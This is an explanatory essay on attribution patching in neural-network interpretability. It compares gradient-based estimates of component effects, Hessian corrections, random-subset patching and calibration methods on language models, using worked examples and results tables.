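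One can also test whether a feature caused a prediction by changing the feature, after choosing what to replace it with. Experiments on the network alone cannot establish a claim about the underlying phenomenon. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a mark that one hospital prints on its X-rays, because that hospital treats the most severe cases. Erasing the mark changes the prediction, which shows that the network relies on it, but does not affect whether the patient has pneumonia.

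## Can the errors be detected and corrected cheaply?

Kramár and colleagues measure the top-ranked components, which exposes false positives but leaves the lower-ranked ones untested. To check for components the ranking may have missed, they also patch the rest in random groups.

### Patching random subsets of the rest

Each trial includes each remaining component with a small probability p, such as 0.01. As in the random-subset search, a component's estimated effect is the difference between the average over trials that included it and the average over trials that didn't. This works if effects are additive, because every other component is equally likely to appear in either group.

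This test can detect components whose effects cancel, but a single test that replaced all the remaining components together would miss them. Suppose replacing A changes the metric by +1 and replacing B changes it by −1. Replacing both has no effect, but only 1% of the subsets with A also include B. B lowers the average change by 0.01 both in subsets with A and in subsets without A, so the difference between the two averages is still 1.

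Kramár and colleagues then use a t-test to check whether the trials rule out an effect of size θ or larger for each remaining component. The component with the weakest evidence sets their confidence that none of them has such an effect. The smallest θ they can rule out at the required confidence level is an upper bound on the effect of any component the ranking missed.

The bound can be loose. Suppose the subsets' effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and we run 10,000 trials with p = 0.01. Each component appears in about 100 trials, so its difference has a standard error of about 0.05. Among a million components with no effect, the largest difference would be about 0.25 by chance, and the 99% bound would be about 0.37. Halving the bound takes four times as many trials. The test is more attractive over a set of prompts, because each trial can use a different pair. There, it needed far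 fewer passes than verifying the top 1,024 nodes on every pair.

Interactions between components are harder to deal with. If each pair of components has a fixed interaction, the expected difference is

effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all the others).

Suppose a component has an effect of 1 and an interaction of −0.5 with each of 200 others. If each component is included in a subset with probability p = 0.01, the expected difference is 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0, because on average the interactions within the subsets cancel the component's effect. More trials would only make the estimate of this wrong value more precise. A smaller p reduces the bias, but each component then appears in fewer trials.

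### A correction from a second backward pass

Zhang and Wang estimate the error itself. The largest term a first-order estimate omits is usually ½dᵀHd, so they divide its magnitude by that of the estimate and call the result the *reliability score*. Despite the name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. At a score of 1, the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could cancel it.

The Hessian H for an activation with 1,000 entries has a million entries, but the score requires only the *Hessian-vector product* Hd, which a program can compute without building H. For example, if M = a₁a₂ + a₁² and both entries of a = (1, 2) are set to zero, the change in the activation is d = (−1, −2).

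1. The first backward pass gives the gradient, (a₂ + 2a₁, a₁), which is (4, 1) at the current values.
2. Multiplying the gradient by d gives a single number, −4a₁ − a₂ = −6, the first-order estimate.
3. A second backward pass differentiates that number with respect to a and gives Hd = (−4, −1).
4. Multiplying by d again and halving gives ½ × (4 + 2) = 3.

The score is 3/6 = 0.5. Adding the omitted term to the estimate gives −6 + 3 = −3, which is exact because M has no higher-order terms.

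When the displacement is too large for one correction, the multi-step version divides it into K equal steps, recomputes the gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and adds up the results. If the Hessian changes smoothly, the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a factor of K², so five steps reduce the bound to 1/25 of its one-step value.

The sigmoid from the section on saturation shows why this may be necessary. The first-order estimate happened to be nearly right for the move from −2 to 6.

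| Method | Estimated change in σ |
|---|---|
| first-order | 0.840 |
| one-step correction | 3.40 |
| five-step correction | 0.907 |
| measured | 0.878 |

At −2 the curve is bending upwards, and the one-step correction assumes that it keeps doing so all the way to 6.

### Errors on the five largest effects

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual completion and "greater-than", in which the model must complete a range of years with a later year. For each combination, they averaged the estimates' errors for the five components with the largest measured effects, then divided by the range of all the measured effects. The first-order errors ran from 7.41% to 68.65%. The table shows the percentage errors for eight combinations, with integrated gradients (IG, ten steps for each component) and GIM, the method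 with the modified backward pass, for comparison.

| Model and task | First-order | One step | Five steps | IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.41 | 0.62 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect object | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 | 24.75 |
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | – | 30.56 |
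| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 | 41.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | – | 89.50 |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65 | 65.58 | 64.41 | 63.91 | 75.07 |

On the indirect-object task, one step reduced GPT-2's error by a third and five steps removed most of the rest. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to displacements so large that the terms beyond the quadratic dominate, as in the sigmoid example. This was the only one of the 14 combinations in which one step increased the error, but nobody can tell from a single corrected estimate whether it has overshot.

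The high errors on factual completion probably have another cause. With enough steps, the multi-step correction and integrated gradients should both converge to the measured effect. Their errors on this task are almost the same, about 64% in Pythia-410M, 41% in Gemma-2-2B and 32% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so both seem to have converged to something other than the measured effect. The paths may not match the interventions used to measure the effect, or the metric may jump between steps. Either way, the 68.65% at the top of the range is a poor estimate of the linear approximation's error.

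GIM's larger errors, mentioned in the section on saturation, appear in every row that includes it except GPT-2 on greater-than. It also recovered fewer of the components with the largest measured effects in 17 of 18 comparisons. In the separate test on Pythia-410M, however, GIM reduced the typical relative error for attention heads from the plain gradient's 4.4% to 2.6%. These results could both be true if GIM improves estimates for the many heads with small effects and worsens them for the few with large ones.

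### Does the curvature come from the component or from later layers?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how later layers respond, and little from the changed component's own activation function. Their evidence comes from neurons, where the second derivative of the activation function had a correlation of only 0.04 with the second derivative of the metric. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's second derivative gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

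This comparison is unfair to the local explanation. Suppose a neuron's input is z, its output is f(z), and later layers turn that output into the metric F(f(z)). By the chain rule, the second derivative of the metric with respect to z is

F′ × f″(z) + F″ × f′(z)².

The test used f″(z) without multiplying it by F′, the gradient of the metric at the neuron's output. F′ can vary in sign and size from neuron to neuron, so f″(z) alone could have almost no correlation with the whole expression, even if later layers were linear and F″ were zero.

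The curvature of a neuron's activation function f affects the estimate from the neuron's input but not the estimate from its output. In the same work, the median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% for inputs and 4.3% for outputs. In Pythia-2.8B, it was 35.4% and 6.2%. This gap suggests that f causes most of the typical error for inputs. For outputs, the Hessian correction improved the estimates by only 2–7%.

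Attention-head outputs have no activation function of their own before they enter the residual stream, so the curvature must come from later layers, and Zhang and Wang's explanation holds in this case.

### A head that the gradient ranked 27th

Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero) shows what the correction can do for a false negative. On 50 indirect-object prompts, its measured effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. The first-order estimate was only 0.174, which put it in 27th place, so testing only the top 20 heads ranked by this estimate would have missed it.

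The one-step correction raised the estimate for L4H11 from 0.174 to 0.404, still only about half of the measured effect, and raised its rank to 12th. The reliability score was (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, well above Zhang and Wang's suggested threshold of 0.3. Across all heads, the top 20 by first-order estimate contained all but one of the top 20 by measured effect, missing only L4H11. The top 20 by corrected estimate contained all of them.

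### How good is the warning?

To test the score more broadly, Zhang and Wang used it to identify bad estimates, those with a relative error above 50%, among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUROC, the chance that a bad estimate has a higher score than an acceptable one, was 0.70. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. At these rates, a model with 1,000 components would produce 400 warnings, 256 of them false, and about 18 bad estimates would go unflagged.

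If the order within the flagged and unflagged groups were random, these rates would give an AUROC of 0.79. The overall value is 0.70, so the order within the groups is worse than random. The score may be useful for separating suspect estimates from the rest, but a component with a score of 5 isn't necessarily more urgent to check than one with a score of 0.5.

Zhang and Wang also report AUROCs above 0.97 after dividing the components into quarters by the size of the displacement or the measured effect and leaving out the lowest quarter. Users can compute the displacement in advance, but dividing by the measured effect requires the measurements that the score is supposed to make unnecessary. Even if the division is valid, one threshold for all components may not work, because scores that separate good estimates from bad ones within each quarter may not be comparable between quarters.

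The text also gives larger improvements from the correction than the main table does. According to the text, one step reduces the error on the five largest attention-head effects by 72–90%. In the table, only one of the 14 combinations of model and task reaches 72% (Gemma-2-2B on greater-than), and the median reduction is about 26%. The higher figures match another table, which gives median errors over all heads, such as a fall from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The correction works better on the typical head, whose estimate was already good, than on the heads with the largest effects, which researchers are looking for.

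The score also cannot detect some errors. In the earlier example of a ReLU that switches off, the estimate was four times too large, but the score is zero because the Hessian is zero at the starting point.

### What a Hessian correction costs

Attribution patching takes little compute because one backward pass gives estimates for every component. The Hessian correction loses this advantage if it treats each component separately, because each one then needs its own second backward pass. That pass takes more compute than the single forward pass that would measure the component's effect exactly. The five-step version needs ten backward passes per component.

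Zhang and Wang describe a shared version that enters all displacements into one Hessian-vector product and reads off each component's part. This takes only about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. But the correction for component i is then

½ × (sum over all components j of dᵢᵀHᵢⱼdⱼ),

which includes its interactions with every other component. Take the metric A × B again, with both A and B falling from 1 to 0. The first-order estimate for replacing A alone is −1, which is exact. The shared pass adds an interaction term of ½ and changes the estimate to −0.5.

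They don't report how the shared and separate versions compare in accuracy. The timings are also odd. On the edges of GPT-2, five steps took 4.5 seconds and one step took 5.8.

A later paper by Zhang and colleagues, which shares two authors with the first, tests a way to remove the interactions. It gives each component's displacement a random sign and averages the products over several passes. The interaction between A and B then adds ½ in half of the passes and subtracts ½ in the other half, so it averages to zero. With many components, however, the average needs too many passes to settle. For the median head of Qwen3-8B on the indirect-object task, the combined size of the interactions was 77 times that of the head's own curvature. The noise would shrink to the size of the curvature only after about 6,000 (77²) passes, which is more than the 1,152 forward passes needed to measure the effects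 of all 1,152 heads.

Correcting only the components that the reliability score flags saves little computation, because computing the score already requires dᵀHd, and the one-step correction then takes a single addition. Zhang and Wang report that correcting the flagged heads of GPT-2 achieved 97% of the possible gain with 28% of the computation, but the 28% seems to leave out computing the scores. Flagging makes more sense before a step that takes a lot of computation, such as measuring a component's influence directly.

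### Learning the error from a few measurements

*Guided-AP*, a method from Zhang and colleagues, corrects the estimates without using second derivatives. It measures the effects of a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the rest. This works if different components have similar errors.

On a single prompt, the method can measure 256 of a layer's neurons (Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 per layer). It sorts the neurons into eight equal groups by the size of their estimates, takes eight at random from each group and measures these 64 exactly. It then adds the median of their errors to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't measure. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

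The median works better than the mean because a few neurons have very large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the median is 0.03, which is close to most of the errors, while the mean is 0.124. On the indirect-object task, using the mean would have reduced the gain from 17.3% to 5.0%. Sampling neurons at random also matters. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings, more than doubling in five and nearly quadrupling in one.

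The main competing method uses the same computing time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. Guided-AP's average error in Gemma-2-9B was lower than this method's by 17% on indirect objects, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, it was lower by 11% to 24%.

Some of this gain may come from rounding. Every effect measured on a prompt is a difference from the same clean value of the metric, so a rounding error in that value shifts all the effects by the same amount. A neuron's effect can be small enough for this shift to matter. When Zhang and colleagues recomputed the reference effects with a more precise final step, the gains for Gemma-2-9B fell to 10%, 23% and 15%. Rounding in the final step can't explain the gains that remain.

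A common shift also can't correct a single false negative. Adding 0.03 to every unmeasured estimate leaves the signed ranking of those neurons unchanged, so a neuron like L4H11, which is far too low on the list because of an error specific to it, would stay there. The shift reduces the total error over thousands of small effects. Both methods already found nearly all of the ten largest effects.

### Errors that recur from prompt to prompt

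A component's error also tends to be similar on different prompts for the same task. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the heads' average errors on one half of a prompt set correlated with those on the other half at 0.57 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues therefore made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate over 100 new prompts.

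On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, with no measurements on the new prompts, even though the calibration had covered only 13–18% of the heads. Using the same 1,600 measurements to estimate the average effects directly gave errors 6 to 15 times as large. Since the measurements and prompts were the same, the likely reason is that a head's error varies less from prompt to prompt than its effect does.

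The correction worked less well on the other tasks. On subject–verb agreement, the improvement was too small to establish, and on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, the correction made the error 52% larger. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause was their choice of measurements. They measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its error there may differ from its usual error. Suppose a head's error is 0.4 on the 10% of prompts with large estimates and −0.1 on the rest. Its average error is −0.05, but calibrating on the large estimates gives a correction of 0.4, and adding this to all the head's estimates would make the average error nine times as large.

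Calibration can also help decide which heads to measure on each new prompt, using the size of each head's error regardless of its sign. A head whose errors alternate between 1 and −1 has an average error of zero, so it needs no average correction, but it is still worth measuring on every prompt. With 16 measurements per prompt, this approach reduced the error on the indirect-object task by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B.

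Calibration takes more time than it saves in a short analysis. Where correcting the averages helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it makes up the calibration time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Using calibration to choose measurements takes 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to make up the time at the smallest budget. At 1,000 prompts, none of 120 comparisons favoured choosing measurements this way, and 108 favoured measuring more of the top-ranked heads.

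### The options on the same hardware

Zhang and colleagues also ran the single-prompt methods on the same neurons of Gemma-2-9B. The table shows the total error as a percentage of the total measured effect, and the seconds needed per layer. The Hessian corrections and integrated gradients treat 256 neurons separately and keep the first-order estimate for the rest.

| Method | Indirect object | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement |
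|---|---|---|---|
| first-order estimate | 1.47%, 0.3 s | 1.83%, 0.3 s | 1.40%, 0.3 s |
| measure the top-ranked | 1.29%, 2.6 s | 1.73%, 1.3 s | 0.91%, 1.7 s |
| the same, ranked with GradDrop | 1.29%, 3.5 s | 1.72%, 2.7 s | 0.90%, 2.6 s |
| one-step Hessian correction | 1.32%, 19 s | 1.76%, 19 s | 1.03%, 19 s |
| five-step Hessian correction | 1.31%, 169 s | 1.76%, 169 s | 0.93%, 170 s |
| integrated gradients, eight steps | 1.31%, 147 s | 1.76%, 147 s | 0.92%, 146 s |
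| Guided-AP | 0.95%, 2.7 s | 1.23%, 1.3 s | 0.72%, 1.6 s |
| measure everything | 0%, 125 s | 0%, 53 s | 0%, 69 s |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336. Even the one-step correction took 7 to 14 times as long as measuring the top-ranked neurons and was less accurate. In another timing test, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because many measurements can run together in a batch. The table doesn't include the shared version of the correction, which would be much faster.

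The best choice also depends on how much error is acceptable. On subject–verb agreement, measuring the 32 top-ranked neurons brought the average error down to 1% in 0.4 seconds, a third of the time Guided-AP needed. On the indirect-object task, reaching 1% took 2,416 measurements and 16 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP with its fixed budget didn't reach 1%.

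The total error can be low even when a component has been missed. If none of the 64 randomly chosen neurons has a large error, we can be 95% confident only that at most about 5% of the layer, or some 650 neurons, do. The random subsets used by Kramár and colleagues include every remaining component many times, so they can give a much stronger guarantee if the effects are roughly additive.
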